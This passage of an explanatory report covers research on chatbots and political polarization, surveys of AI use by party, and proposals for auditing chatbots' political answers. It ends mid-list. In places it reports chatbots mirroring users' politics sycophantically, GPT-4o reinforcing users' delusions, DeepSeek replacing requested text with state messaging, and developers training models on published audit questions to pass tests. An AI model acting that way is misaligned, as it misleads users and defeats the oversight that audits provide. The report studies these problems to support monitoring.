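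False beliefs about the other party are one cause of hostility toward it. *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (Lira Luttges, Castelo and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments, with 3,960 partisans, testing whether a chatbot can correct those beliefs. In one, 500 Democrats and Republicans spent ten minutes discussing the environment with a version of GPT-4o that represented a typical member of the other party. Their estimates of what that party believes became 0.39 points more accurate on a five-point scale, and their feelings toward it became 4.3 points warmer on a scale from 0 to 100.

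That experiment had no comparison group, but another did. Democrats who talked with a Republican chatbot rated Republicans at 29 out of 100 afterward. Those who debated cats and dogs with a chatbot, or played the video game Space Invaders, rated Republicans at 17. In a further experiment, participants had to choose between talking with a real opponent for three minutes and thinking about their own death for three minutes. After a chat with an opposing chatbot, 67 percent chose the opponent, compared with 61 percent after a chat about cats and dogs.

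The chatbots exaggerated the parties' differences on the environment. The Republican chatbot expressed less concern than real Republicans did, and the Democratic one expressed more than real Democrats did. The Republican chatbot still helped correct Democrats' beliefs about Republicans because those beliefs had been even less accurate. But the same chatbot could give someone who already understands the other party a less accurate view of it.

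In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026) had 1,983 Americans discuss an issue of their choice with a version of GPT-4.1 in September 2025. They varied whether the chatbot presented itself as a member of the participant's own party or the other one, and whether it agreed or disagreed with the participant. They measured affective polarization as the difference between participants' warmth toward their own party and toward the opposing one. This difference averaged 47.5 points at the start.

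Compared with people whose chatbot shared both their party and their opinion, those whose chatbot was from the other party but agreed with them ended up 5.3 points less polarized, mostly because they felt warmer toward that party. Those whose chatbot was from their own party but disagreed with them ended up 3.1 points less polarized, mainly because they felt colder toward their own party. The measure counts this as depolarization, even though feeling colder toward one's own party doesn't improve feelings toward the other. Participants' own policy positions did not change meaningfully in any group.

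A chatbot that shares the user's party and opinion is a reasonable stand-in for a politically sycophantic one. But because every participant had a political conversation, the experiment can't show whether the agreeable partisan chatbot increased hostility or merely failed to reduce it. Participants found the conversations that challenged their expectations less satisfying, so companies have little commercial reason to offer them.

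### How long the effects last

Most experiments end within an hour, but some teams contacted their participants again.

| Experiment | What changed | Immediate effect | Later effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues | Opinions on British political issues | About 9 points with GPT-4o | 36–42% of it remained after a month |
| Velez and colleagues, smaller test | Opinions of social media | 0.17 standard deviations | 0.10 after three weeks |
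| Lira Luttges and colleagues | Democrats' warmth toward Republicans | 0.46 standard deviations | 0.05 after a week, not significant |
| Kim and colleagues | Difference in warmth toward the two parties | 3.1 to 5.3 points | No significant effect after at least four weeks |

Changes of opinion persisted more than changes of feeling. One possible explanation is that people remember an argument or a fact after the conversation, whereas a week of ordinary political news can reduce their warmth toward an opposing party. If the 0.36 standard deviation effect of the open conversation about basic income faded at the same rate as the effects in the British study, it would be about 0.13 to 0.15 after a month, still roughly four times the effect of eight weeks of hidden persuasion.

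Small effects could also accumulate if people heard the same slant repeatedly. The weekly surveys by Velez and colleagues showed no such growth over the treatment period, and people whose conversations offered more opportunities for hidden arguments did not change their opinions more. But most participants encountered only a few of these arguments, far fewer than someone who asks a chatbot about politics every day would.

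No experiment has covered years of freely chosen use. Random assignment lets researchers identify cause, but it takes away people's choice of chatbot or topic, and those choices may themselves reinforce opinions. *Generative Echo Chamber?* (Sharma, Liao and Xiao, 2024) was an early study of one such choice, the selective search for information with AI. A person who picks an agreeable chatbot, asks it leading questions and returns to it for years may be affected quite differently from someone who talks with an assigned chatbot for ten minutes.

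Even a well-run eight-week experiment could not detect a spiral in which different chatbots, along with their audiences, drift apart politically, because the researchers study only one chatbot and do not retrain it on its users' feedback.

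## Surveys and usage data on trust, use and division

Surveys and usage records can show how many people ask AI about politics, and whether Democrats and Republicans differ in how much they trust it or which chatbots they use.

### How many people ask AI about politics

Estimates of how many American adults use AI for election information in 2026 range from 8 percent (Pew Research Center) to 40 percent (National Conference on Citizenship and the Carter Center). Differences in the survey questions can produce a gap that wide.

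In mid-October, Pew asked 5,273 adults whether they were using chatbots for information about that year's elections (Van Green, 2026, *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information*). Other pollsters asked about plans to use them, or about politics in general. *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (caucusai, 2026) describes a poll of 1,892 registered voters, and Verasight's *Views on AI in elections* (2026) covers 1,000 adults. Metaxa and Engler cite two further polls.

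| What people reported | Who and when | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using chatbots for information about the 2026 elections | Adults, October | 8% | Van Green |
| Planning to seek political information from chatbots | Registered voters, May | 15% | caucusai |
| Being very or somewhat likely to use chatbots to learn about candidates or elections | Voters, February | 39% | Metaxa and Engler |
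| Having used AI to understand politics, at least rarely | Americans, March | 39% | Metaxa and Engler |
| Ever using chatbots to learn about politics | Adults, April | up to 44% | Verasight |

Someone who once asked ChatGPT what a filibuster is could count as a user in the March and April polls but not in Pew's. A voter who said in February that they were "somewhat likely" to consult a chatbot may never have done so.

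In August 2026, Pew asked how often people get news from chatbots. According to Haner (2026), 3 percent answered "often", 12 percent "sometimes", 20 percent "rarely" and 65 percent "never". The headline figure for people who get news from chatbots could therefore be 3, 15 or 35 percent, depending on which answers it includes.

*Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that 13 percent of adults answered "yes" when Pew asked in February whether they use chatbots to get news. In 2025, when fewer people used chatbots, 25 percent said they got news from them at least rarely. Many people who rarely get news from chatbots probably answer "no" to a yes-or-no question. Questions about reliance also produce low figures. In a Gallup poll from May, 7 percent said they relied on AI "a great deal" or "a fair amount" for news, according to Semafor's *Americans aren't using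 AI for news, poll finds* (2026).

Survey questions about chatbots also miss the AI text that people see most often, the summaries in search results. In *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results*, Eddy (2026) reports that 77 percent of adults see these summaries at least sometimes. The share who see them often or extremely often rose from 45 percent in 2025 to 59 percent in 2026. A voter who has never opened ChatGPT can still read an AI-written paragraph about a candidate. Search engines show the summaries to users of every party, so a slant in them would work more like a slant in the shared chatbot from the earlier worked example than like one in a chatbot partisans pick for themselves.

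How much harm a slant could do depends partly on how many people see it. In the smaller test by Velez and colleagues, favorable answers about social media moved opinions 0.17 standard deviations further than balanced ones. If slanted election answers had the same effect, and influenced only the people who received them, the average adult's opinion would shift by about 0.01 standard deviations if 8 percent of adults used AI this way and 0.07 if 40 percent did.

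### Trust by party and age

Rozado warned that the public could split over whether to trust AI. So far, surveys do not show Republicans using chatbots less than Democrats or distrusting AI more, even though Republicans see more left-wing slant in chatbots.

The table combines Pew's February survey with a summer survey of 1,320 adults reported in the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In Pew's figures, each party includes independents who lean toward it.

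| | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Use chatbots | 50% | 49% |
| Lack confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 65% | 53% |
| Expect AI to harm the accuracy of online news and information | 57% | 45% |
| Expect AI to improve that accuracy | 9% | 15% |

Democrats are more distrustful than Republicans on these questions. The gap on the question about companies is new, since Gottfried and colleagues found no meaningful difference between the parties on it in 2024.

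Distrusting AI in general is different from believing that a particular chatbot is biased. In the experiment by DiGiuseppe and Robison, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to think ChatGPT was biased against their party. But a Republican who believes ChatGPT leans left may still use it every day at work. A Democrat may find its political answers fair but distrust the company behind it, or worry that other people will use AI to fill the web with fake news.

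Few people in either party seem ready to treat chatbots as authorities on voting. In the Verasight poll, 63 percent were not comfortable using one to help choose a candidate. AP-NORC (2026), a polling center run by the Associated Press and the research organization NORC, found that 49 percent of adults had little or no confidence that information from chatbots or AI search results is reliable and factual, though confidence had improved somewhat since 2024. Even among people who ever get news from chatbots, 57 percent told Pew they come across inaccurate information there at least sometimes.

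Chatbot use differs much more by age than by party. About 66 percent of adults under 30 use chatbots, compared with 23 percent of those 65 and older. Use also differs by income, at 66 percent among upper-income adults and 41 percent among lower-income ones. If chatbots change political opinions, the direct effects should appear first among younger and richer people.

Young adults' trust in AI varies with the survey question. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center survey, 63 percent of adults under 30 expected AI to harm the accuracy of online news, compared with 43 percent of those 65 and older. But YouGov found that 31 percent of Generation Z considered AI summaries more trustworthy than traditional search results, compared with about 20 percent of people overall. Someone can expect AI to make the web less reliable and still prefer a summary to a page of links.

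In the same YouGov survey, about 30 percent of urban residents considered the summaries more trustworthy than ordinary results, compared with 8 percent of rural residents. Rural Americans are more Republican on average, but they are also older, so the urban-rural gap is weak evidence of a partisan gap.

### Which party uses which chatbot

ChatGPT's popularity limits how far supporters of different parties can have sorted themselves into separate chatbots. In Pew's February survey, 44 percent of adults used ChatGPT, 24 percent Gemini, 17 percent Copilot, 14 percent Meta AI, 8 percent Grok, 6 percent Claude and 3 percent Character.ai. These shares add up to 116 percent, but only 49 percent of adults use any chatbot, so users average more than two each.

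The figures also imply that only about 5 percent of adults use chatbots but not ChatGPT. Even if all of them were Republicans, roughly three-quarters of Republican chatbot users would still use ChatGPT. But people could use ChatGPT for work and Grok for politics, and a question about which chatbots they ever use would not reveal that.

The best evidence that politics affects the choice comes from X. Users there can reply to a post and tag Grok, or a bot from the AI search company Perplexity, to ask whether the post is true. In *@Grok Is This True?*, Renault, Mosleh and Rand analyzed such requests in English from February to September 2025. An early version of the study counted 1.67 million requests, and *Fact-check?* (2026) gives a later count of 1.56 million.

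People who asked Grok were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, while Perplexity's users leaned Democratic. Since both bots answer on X, the politics of X's users as a whole can't explain this difference. But politics may not be the only reason. Grok is X's own bot, for instance, so Perplexity may attract people who already use it elsewhere.

Both bots were more likely to rate posts from Republican-leaning accounts as inaccurate, so Republicans who turned to Grok did not simply get reassurance. Users from both parties were also more likely to request checks of Republicans' posts than of Democrats'. When both bots rated the same post, they agreed 52.6 percent of the time, and in 13.6 percent of cases one rated the claim true and the other rated it false. Disagreement between the bots need not come from politics, since professional fact-checkers agreed with each other on only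 64 percent of ratings in the early version of the study.

A bot's name can cause a partisan reaction. In the same team's experiment with 1,592 Americans, Democrats and Republicans responded differently to Grok's fact-checks when they knew Grok had written them. Perplexity's name had no such effect.

A public request on X is also an unusual way to use a chatbot. *Fact-check?* notes that some people tag a bot to mock the person who wrote the post, not because they doubt the claim. The replies often reach small audiences, but they may be the only correction readers see. *Asking Grok* (2026) examined 69,157 posts where someone had called on Grok, and only 4.9 percent had received a Community Note, a correction or explanation written by X's volunteer contributors.

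Openly partisan chatbots would make it easier for people to sort themselves by politics, but the Washington Post's test of Arya, Gab's conservative chatbot, showed that a chatbot labeled partisan doesn't always give partisan answers. Pew's list of seven brands did not include Arya, and Musk's Grok had less than a fifth of ChatGPT's share.

### Reddit after the release of ChatGPT

*Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse* (Wang, Anbudurai and colleagues, 2026) looks directly for division on r/politics, Reddit's largest political forum, before and after OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. The data include 6.9 million posts and comments by 334,002 people.

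To measure political slant, the researchers compared the words in each comment with speeches in Congress from 2021, in which Democrats more often used phrases such as "gun violence" and Republicans more often used phrases such as "gas prices". They scored each comment from −1 (liberal) to +1 (conservative). They then labeled each person liberal, conservative or neutral based on the average score of that person's comments from June through November 2021.

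People's political language may change every winter, so a simple comparison of fall and winter would be misleading. The researchers therefore subtracted the change that occurred a year earlier, a method called difference-in-differences:

effect = (winter 2022–23 − fall 2022) − (winter 2021–22 − fall 2021)

Liberals' comments became more liberal and conservatives' more conservative. The average change was large enough to move a typical liberal or conservative into the most extreme 30 percent of their own side. But toxicity, a measure of insults, threats and similar language, fell enough to move a typical comment to around the 20th percentile, and hostility also fell.

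Wang and colleagues attribute the wider divide to mirroring. Comments that showed signs of AI writing were more likely to echo the position of the post they answered. This strengthened agreement within parties more than it softened disagreement between them.

The timing fits this explanation, but also others. The midterm elections took place three weeks before ChatGPT's release, and in January 2023 the new Republican majority in the House needed 15 ballots to elect a speaker. Nothing similar happened in the comparison year. The researchers report that their tests make the midterms and wider trends on Reddit unlikely explanations. Those tests don't rule out every other change in the news that winter.

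The size of the effect is another reason for doubt. Pew found that only 18 percent of American adults had used ChatGPT by July 2023, more than four months after the study period ended. Reddit users may have adopted it sooner, but a new tool could have changed the average comment so much only through heavy use or strong indirect influence.

The team also had no record of who used ChatGPT, so it relied on signs such as a comment's length, its predictability and its score from an AI detector that OpenAI released in 2019. The detector's scores can't be literal probabilities, because it gave the average comment only a 28.6 percent probability of being human, although three of the four three-month periods in the data came before ChatGPT existed. The researchers correctly argue that random errors average out over millions of comments, but a detector that systematically mistakes polished human writing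 for AI would still mislead them.

The way the researchers labeled people could also create an appearance of polarization. The labels are based partly on comments from fall 2021, which is also the "before" period of the comparison year. Someone without strong political views who happened to write about gas prices that fall could be labeled conservative, then return to more neutral language in winter. The table uses invented numbers to show how this could affect the average score of people labeled conservative.

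| | Fall | Winter | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021–22 (comparison year) | 0.030 | 0.020 | −0.010 |
| 2022–23 (ChatGPT released) | 0.020 | 0.020 | 0 |
| Estimated effect | | | +0.010 |

Nobody became more conservative in 2022–23, but subtracting the earlier decline produces a positive effect. This error would be largest among people who comment rarely, because a label based on only a few comments is unreliable. The team found the wider divide mainly among less active users. It attributes this to heavier use of ChatGPT, and those users' comments did show stronger signs of AI writing. Relabeling people by their comments from June through August 2021 would show how much of the result remains.

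The fall in toxicity doesn't have this problem, because the labels don't depend on toxicity. But toxicity also fell in comments that showed little sign of AI writing. Wang and colleagues suggest that politer AI-assisted comments changed the tone of the whole forum, though an unrelated event that calmed the forum would produce the same pattern. Politer comments also don't prove that affective polarization fell, because people can write politely about a party they dislike.

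### What company records could settle

Researchers have data on an early step in each of the three main pathways to division. Republicans and Democrats judge AI and its bias differently (distrust), they favor different bots for fact-checks on X (sorting), and chatbots can adapt their answers to a user's politics (mirroring). Whether any of this pushes the parties apart in ordinary use is still mostly conjecture. The Reddit study offers some support for mirroring, but its design can't clearly separate ChatGPT's influence from other causes.

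Chatbot companies hold much of the missing evidence. Metaxa and Engler point out that only the provider has a user's long-term chat history. Providers can also know which model version wrote each answer, whether memory was on, and how the user rated the answer.

A company could test for distrust by checking whether users from one party stop asking political questions, or leave, after a public accusation of bias. Several companies would have to compare their users' politics and disclose whose ratings they use in training to test for sorting. The spiral that Törnberg and colleagues simulated requires each chatbot to learn mainly from its own audience, and outsiders can't see whether that happens.

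Mirroring would be the easiest to study within one company. Researchers could compare the answers that Democrats and Republicans receive to similar questions, as the Princeton audit did with 160 ChatGPT users, but over years and with far more people. If a company gave a memory feature to a random group of users first, it could also compare that group's opinions with other users'.

To study this, a company would have to survey the same volunteers repeatedly and, with their permission, link their answers to their conversations. Conversation logs alone would not be enough, because most users never state their party or describe how their opinions have changed.

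## Proposals for regular independent audits and public reports

Outsiders cannot study a company's chat records without its cooperation, but they can keep asking its chatbot questions and save the answers. Researchers, think tanks and election observers have proposed ways to do this regularly. Their plans differ in who would run the tests, which version of the chatbot would be tested and what companies would have to publish.

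### Why one audit goes out of date

Metaxa and Engler base their case for longitudinal monitoring on four properties of chatbots, which they abbreviate as "DEEP": dynamic, ephemeral, embedded and personalized.

A chatbot can answer the same question differently over time because its answers vary at random, the web pages it searches change, and developers can adjust the model without announcing it. The answers are also short-lived. Google's AI summaries, for example, disappear when the user closes the page. The model is also part of a larger product. Filters may block or alter a request before the model receives it, and a phone may run a smaller model than the website does. Finally, personalization gives different users different answers.

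Frequent testing helps with the first two problems, because it catches changes and preserves the answers, but it doesn't help with the other two. An auditor who tests the wrong version of a chatbot every day, or tests only as an anonymous user, will still miss what many people see.

Metaxa and Engler compare monitoring to long-running surveys that follow the same families or workers for years. One such project covered the 2024 US presidential election. According to MIT CSAIL's *Peering inside political AI*, researchers gave 12 models more than 12,000 prompts almost daily from July through November and collected over 16 million responses.

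### What AI Watchman recorded

Metaxa also helped build AI Watchman, a public system that tracks which subjects models refuse to discuss. Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*. The team chose 421 topics, mostly from the Pew Research Center's list of research subjects, and matched them to 3,121 Wikipedia pages. About every two weeks, the system sends each page to GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and DeepSeek with the instruction "repeat after me" and counts the refusals. Hardly anyone would ask a chatbot to do this, but the text of each page never changes, so a new refusal must be caused by something other than the text.

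GPT-5 refused 1.2 percent of the pages and GPT-4.1 refused 3.9 percent. DeepSeek refused about 31 percent of pages on subjects that are sensitive in China, compared with 0.4 percent for GPT-5.

Two sudden changes in refusal rates attracted the most attention. Between August 18 and September 1, 2025, during the war in Gaza, GPT-4.1's refusal rate for pages about Israel's global image rose from 20 to 60 percent. In early September, as Texas legislators passed a bill against abortion medication, GPT-5's refusal rate on abortion rose from 0 to 20 percent, and GPT-4.1's reached 30 percent about a week later.

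These percentages represent very few pages. The increase on GPT-5 came from two pages, "History of abortion" and "Medical abortion". Each topic has at most ten pages, so the increase on Israel came from no more than four pages. GPT-5 showed no similar increase on Israel.

To test whether chance explained the abortion refusals, the team sent several pages to GPT-4.1 another 100 times each. The model refused "History of abortion" every time and an unrelated page, "Skilled worker", never. It also refused "Anti-abortion movements" 75 times, although it had not refused that page in the regular rounds. The refusals were therefore not due to chance, but a single query can easily mislead about a page that the model refuses three times out of four. The team also had no set of 100 repeats from August for comparison.

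Dai and colleagues conclude that refusals on abortion probably increased. They can only speculate about why, since OpenAI announced no policy change and an unrelated update could have caused the increase. They present the result as a starting point for further investigation.

A refusal count is also a rough measure of political caution. About 70 percent of GPT-4.1's refusals cited the length of the text, although the model repeated many longer pages. DeepSeek sometimes replaced the text about Taiwan with a statement that the island is an "inalienable part of China". The system does not count that as a refusal, although it shows political bias more clearly than most of the counted refusals do. Newer models more often summarize or cut sensitive material instead of refusing to repeat it, so a monitor that counts only refusals will miss a growing number of these cases.

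Running AI Watchman weekly for a year would cost between $11,180 and $14,300 in fees to the AI companies. But Metaxa and Engler recommend repeating each prompt 15 to 25 times to get a reliable result. With 20 repeats, the same schedule would cost roughly $224,000 to $286,000 for only three models. Metaxa and Engler want AI companies to offer researchers cheaper access, and foundations and universities to share the work.

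### The app and the programming interface

AI Watchman, like many audits, reaches models through an API, which lets software query a model directly. Most people instead use an app or website, where the company adds a system prompt, filters and memory. OpenAI raised this difference when it objected to Convovo's test of voting advice. Princeton's Algorithms+Elections Project makes the same criticism of election audits in general, citing the LLM Election Observatory, another monitoring project, as an example.

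In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) tested how much results differ between the ChatGPT website and the API. They had a language model play a user with delusional or conspiratorial ideas in 56 conversations of 20 turns each, half on the website and half through the API. People then graded every reply. GPT-4o showed almost twice as much harmful behavior, such as reinforcing a delusion, through the API as on the website. For GPT-5, the difference was smaller, with more harmful behavior on the website.

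The team also compared its October 2025 results for GPT-5 with an August test that used the same prompts and API model name. In August, harmful behavior was about ten times as common as helpful behavior, such as pushing back. By October, the ratio had roughly reversed. The exact ratios are unreliable because each condition had only 14 conversations, but a reversal that large would make an August audit useless for describing the October model.

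Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) ran a larger comparison for *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*. They sent identical questions to versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini through the API and the chatbot interface within seconds of each other. The models scored on average 3.4 percentage points higher through the API, and a model's rank among the seven systems often differed between the two.

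The biggest gap between the app and the API was on a test of sycophancy, where Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 28.4 points worse in the app. The test presents a personal conflict in two opposite versions and penalizes a model that sides with the writer both times. Adding a copy of the app's system prompt to the API requests barely reduced the average gap across tests.

Neither study covered party politics, and the companies do not reveal exactly which model version answers in the app. But both studies cast doubt on whether an auditor can test the API and correct for a known error, because the app may do better or worse than the API depending on the model and the behavior.

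When testing the app is impractical, an auditor can build a copy from the underlying model and the product's system prompt. *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (2025) warns that a copy may be meaningless if the auditor doesn't know both, and recommends checking the copy against the real chatbot.

Some monitors already test consumer AI products directly. Voting Monitor's *2026 Senate Toss-Ups* tracks daily how they answer questions about the races that decided control of the Senate, and has collected 274,931 responses. But testing through an app is slower than using an API, and companies' terms of service may forbid automated use. Metaxa and Engler want legislators to protect researchers from lawsuits over this kind of testing.

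### Who would audit, and what the public would see

People on both the left and the right support more openness. In *AI Transparency*, the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports President Trump's agenda, calls on Congress to make large AI developers publish how they want their models to behave and how the models perform in tests. The proposal would let companies choose their models' politics as long as the public can see the choice.

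| Proposal | Who tests | When | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaxa and Engler | Independent researchers | For example, daily or weekly | A lasting record of answers and changes |
| Rozado | Independent monitoring organizations | Continuously | Measures of each system's political bias |
| America First Policy Institute | AI developers | For each model | Specifications, test methods and results |

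The institute's plan would reveal what outsiders cannot measure, such as the values a company tried to train into its model. Its weakness is that the developer still designs the neutrality test and reports the score. Under the other two plans, an outside monitor can detect a change in answers but often cannot find its cause. A specification and an independent test are most useful together because readers can then compare the company's stated intentions with the model's behavior.

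Rozado does not trust any single test of bias, and his report shows how a monitor could combine several. He measured 20 chatbot models in four ways:

- whether their wording resembled that of Democrats or Republicans in Congress
- which policies they recommended
- how favorably they described public figures
- how they answered political questionnaires

He then standardized the results, so that each score shows how far a model is from the average of the models tested, and averaged the four scores. This reduces the influence of any one flawed test. But if every chatbot moved equally far to the left, the standardized scores would stay the same, so a monitor that wants to detect such a shift must also publish the original measurements. Rozado acknowledges that a different mix of tests could produce a different ranking.

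*Auditing large language models* (Mökander and colleagues, 2023) proposes audits at three levels: the company, the model and the products built on it. The Grok incidents of 2025 illustrate why all three matter. An audit of xAI could have examined who was allowed to change the system prompt. Testing Grok on X might have caught the antisemitic posts, which a test of the underlying model could have missed.

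Someone also has to decide what counts as a proper audit. In *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards* (2024), Manheim and colleagues drew on fields such as aviation and financial accounting to argue that fixed standards would soon become outdated and that a permanent board should keep revising them. A board could stop companies from choosing whichever method of measuring political bias gives them the best score. But it would also become a target for political pressure, because a decision about what counts as neutral could affect every chatbot.

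Election observers could do some of the auditing through their existing organizations. NDI's *Synthetic Voices, Real Voters* (2026), a guide for nonpartisan citizen observers, includes a chapter on monitoring chatbots as sources of voter information. Observers know local parties and election rules, which would help in countries that American researchers seldom study, but their work tends to be concentrated around elections.

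Companies have been disclosing less about their models, which makes outside tests more important. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, a Stanford-led project, scores developers on 100 indicators of what they publish. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. IBM scored 95 and xAI scored 14, even though xAI had begun publishing Grok's system prompts that year. The index does not test for political bias, so a company with a slanted chatbot could still score well. But a low score means that outsiders have little information to explain any slant they find.

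### Partisan auditors, leaked questions and privacy

Many people who want audits have political views of their own, so each political side has some reason to distrust an audit by the other. Rozado published his report with the conservative Manhattan Institute. Metaxa and Engler call a Trump administration order on AI purchasing "misguided and harmful", and they doubt that political neutrality is good for the public when misinformation is more common on the right.

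Publishing an audit's questions and answers is a partial remedy for bias, because opponents can then repeat the test or score the answers themselves, as one critic did with the Washington Post's 30-word test. But publication can't correct a biased choice of questions unless someone pays for a second audit. Having people from several parties approve the questions beforehand would deal with the problem earlier.

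Companies can train their models on published audit questions. To detect this, auditors can keep some questions secret and compare results on the two sets. If a chatbot's score improves by ten points on the public questions but only one point on equally difficult secret ones, its developer has probably trained it for the test. Secret questions require more trust in the auditor, so auditors should publish them after their last use.

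Questions that look like a test can also distort the result, as Törnberg and Schimmel found when models treated an anonymous questionnaire as coming from a researcher. Audit prompts should therefore resemble ordinary requests, including some that are vague or badly spelled.

Regular reports could reassure the public while giving it little information. If a law required developers to publish "neutrality results", they might publish a page of scores near 99 percent, with no sample size or examples of failures. OpenAI's figure of less than 0.01 percent had much the same problem. A useful report has to include the number of relevant answers, the definition of a failure and enough examples for readers to judge the scoring.

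Audits that use real accounts are the most realistic, but they put users' privacy at risk. An answer that draws on memory may mention someone's job, illness or politics. In the Princeton audit, participants reviewed every answer before sharing it, and the researchers ran software to remove sensitive details. These precautions are necessary, but they prevent outsiders from seeing all the data. The people most worried about privacy may also refuse to take part. Simulated accounts avoid the privacy problem, but their invented histories may be simpler and more partisan than real ones.

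Some evidence suggests that outside audits lead to improvements. AlgorithmWatch's *Large Language Models Continue To Be Unreliable Concerning Elections* reports that the group's research on German state elections in 2024 substantially improved Microsoft Copilot's safeguards against election misinformation in German. Limited access to data restricted the group's work on other chatbots. Misinformation is easier to correct than political slant, though, because people can usually agree on facts such as the date of an election.

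### Competition as an alternative

Kuenzler and Schmid doubt that audits can do enough. They point out that audits under European law take place mostly before release, and that the provider is responsible for much of the later monitoring. Bias in communication can also be too subtle to measure objectively.

Kuenzler and Schmid would put more weight on competition and user participation, as a complement to regulation. If new companies could enter the market easily, no single chatbot's slant would dominate public debate. Users would also have a say in how companies collect data, train models and evaluate answers. Kuenzler and Schmid argue that this approach would address companies' incentives, whereas moderation only removes individual bad outputs.

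Their criticism applies most strongly to tests that a company runs once before release. Independent monitoring of the finished product addresses much of it. Hundreds of matched requests can also reveal a slant that can't be seen in any single answer, such as the unequal help given to the two campaign volunteers.

Competition for users risks making chatbots diverge politically, as they did in the simulation by Törnberg and colleagues. And customers who see a chatbot as unbiased when it agrees with them won't reward a company for reducing its bias.

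Competition works better if customers can use independent audits to compare chatbots. People from different parties could improve the audits by helping to choose the questions and rate the answers. If only the most engaged users took part, they could pull a chatbot toward their own views.

### A worked schedule

Suppose an independent group audits six chatbots every month. The numbers in this example are invented, but most of the methods come from the studies above.

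A panel with members from several parties would agree on 100 disputes about values, ten in each of ten subject areas. Each dispute would have three prompts, such as a question about whether Congress should raise the minimum wage, a request for an essay in favor, and a request for an essay against. The panel would publish half of the disputes and keep the rest secret. It would replace a few secret ones every three months and measure changes between rounds only on disputes used in both. Questions of fact would go into a separate test, scored for accuracy.

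**Simulated users.** The group sends every prompt through the consumer app from three kinds of account: one without a history, one whose earlier chats suggest a Democrat and one whose chats suggest a Republican. It repeats each prompt 20 times, which makes

300 prompts × 3 accounts × 20 repeats = 18,000 answers per chatbot

This would take 15 days at the pace Wang and colleagues used in their app tests, 150 queries every three hours. A smaller weekly test through the API could catch sudden changes between audits. The difference between the answers given to the Democratic and Republican accounts shows how far the chatbot mirrors its users.

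Some of the tests should be longer conversations. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) describes a useful example, an experiment in which six systems held a total of 7,500 conversations with users whose political identity was assigned at random. One topic was the trivial dispute over whether pineapple belongs on pizza. All six systems accommodated the user on pizza, but five held firm on climate change and Nazism. The pizza question showed that those five could accommodate users but didn't on settled subjects.

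Twice a year, and again before a national election, volunteers from each party send some of the audit questions through their own accounts, with the chatbot's memory on and off. The volunteers review the answers before publication, and the group publishes only averages.

Two models from different companies act as judges. They score each answer to a neutral question from −2 (strongly favors the left) to +2 (strongly favors the right), compare the paired essays for quality, and record refusals separately. No model grades its own company's chatbot. Democrats, Republicans and independents rate a random sample of the same answers, and the group reports their ratings separately.

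The judges are also models that can change, so each month they rescore a fixed set of old answers. If those scores move, a judge has changed, and the group must correct for that before comparing the chatbots.

**Threshold.** Some change from month to month is chance. If repeated answers to the same neutral question have a standard deviation of 0.8 points, the standard error of a change in the average score is

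0.8 × √(2 / (number of questions × repeats))

The group investigates a change of more than three standard errors. The table shows how large that is for accounts without a history.

| Repeats per question | One subject area (10 questions) | All 100 questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.07 points | 0.34 points |
| 5 | 0.48 points | 0.15 points |
| 20 | 0.24 points | 0.08 points |

If an audit collected one answer per question, a chatbot's answers on taxes could shift by a full point without triggering an investigation. Collecting 20 answers per question would allow the audit to detect a shift equivalent to one answer in four moving by one point.

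The threshold is strict because the group makes many comparisons. Testing six chatbots on ten subject areas every month produces 720 a year. At the usual 5 percent significance level, about 36 of them would look like real changes by chance alone. At a threshold of three standard errors, the number falls to about two, and repeating the test before publication would remove most of those.

Suppose a chatbot's average score on taxes moves from −0.10 to −0.40. The change of 0.30 points exceeds the threshold, so the group repeats the test and asks the company whether it has changed the model, the system prompt or the search tool. If the shift persists, the group reports that the answers have changed, but doesn't attribute this to a political decision without separate evidence.

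**Public report.** Each monthly report contains:

- the product, visible model version, test dates and account settings
- the public questions and the simulated users' answers to them
- scores for each subject area, with margins of error and refusal counts
- the difference between answers to Democratic and Republican accounts
- ratings by people from each party, and how well the automated judges matched them
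- confirmed changes, the company's explanation and corrections to earlier reports
- the auditors' funding and political affiliations

When the group retires a secret question, it publishes that question with all the answers from simulated users, so that critics can score them again.

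## Government rules on political bias in AI

Neither the United States nor the European Union requires a regular independent audit of chatbots' political answers. The US government has set a neutrality standard for the models it buys but leaves the testing to the companies that sell them. EU law makes some large online services pay for outside audits but sets no standard of political neutrality. In July 2026, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) proposed treating a hidden political agenda in a chatbot as deceiving customers.

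### The models Washington buys

President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", on July 23, 2025. It sets two principles for the language models that federal agencies buy. The first, truth-seeking, requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully, give priority to historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty when the evidence is incomplete or contradictory. The second, ideological neutrality, requires a model to be a nonpartisan tool and bars its developer from intentionally building partisan or ideological judgments into its answers unless the user asks for them or can readily find out about them.

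The ban on built-in judgments applies only to those a developer adds intentionally, so it may not cover a political lean that comes from the training text without anyone intending it. The order also allows judgments that users can discover, and a vendor can meet this requirement by disclosing the system prompt.

The order's examples of bias are all left-wing. Three digital rights groups, Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF (2026), point out that the ideas it lists as objectionable include critical race theory, "transgenderism", unconscious bias and systemic racism. An agency that built a test from this list would look for left-wing bias and could miss right-wing bias.

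Russell Vought, the director of the White House budget office, turned the principles into contract terms in December 2025 with memo M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025). Whenever an agency seeks to buy a language model, it must request four things from the vendor:

- an acceptable use policy
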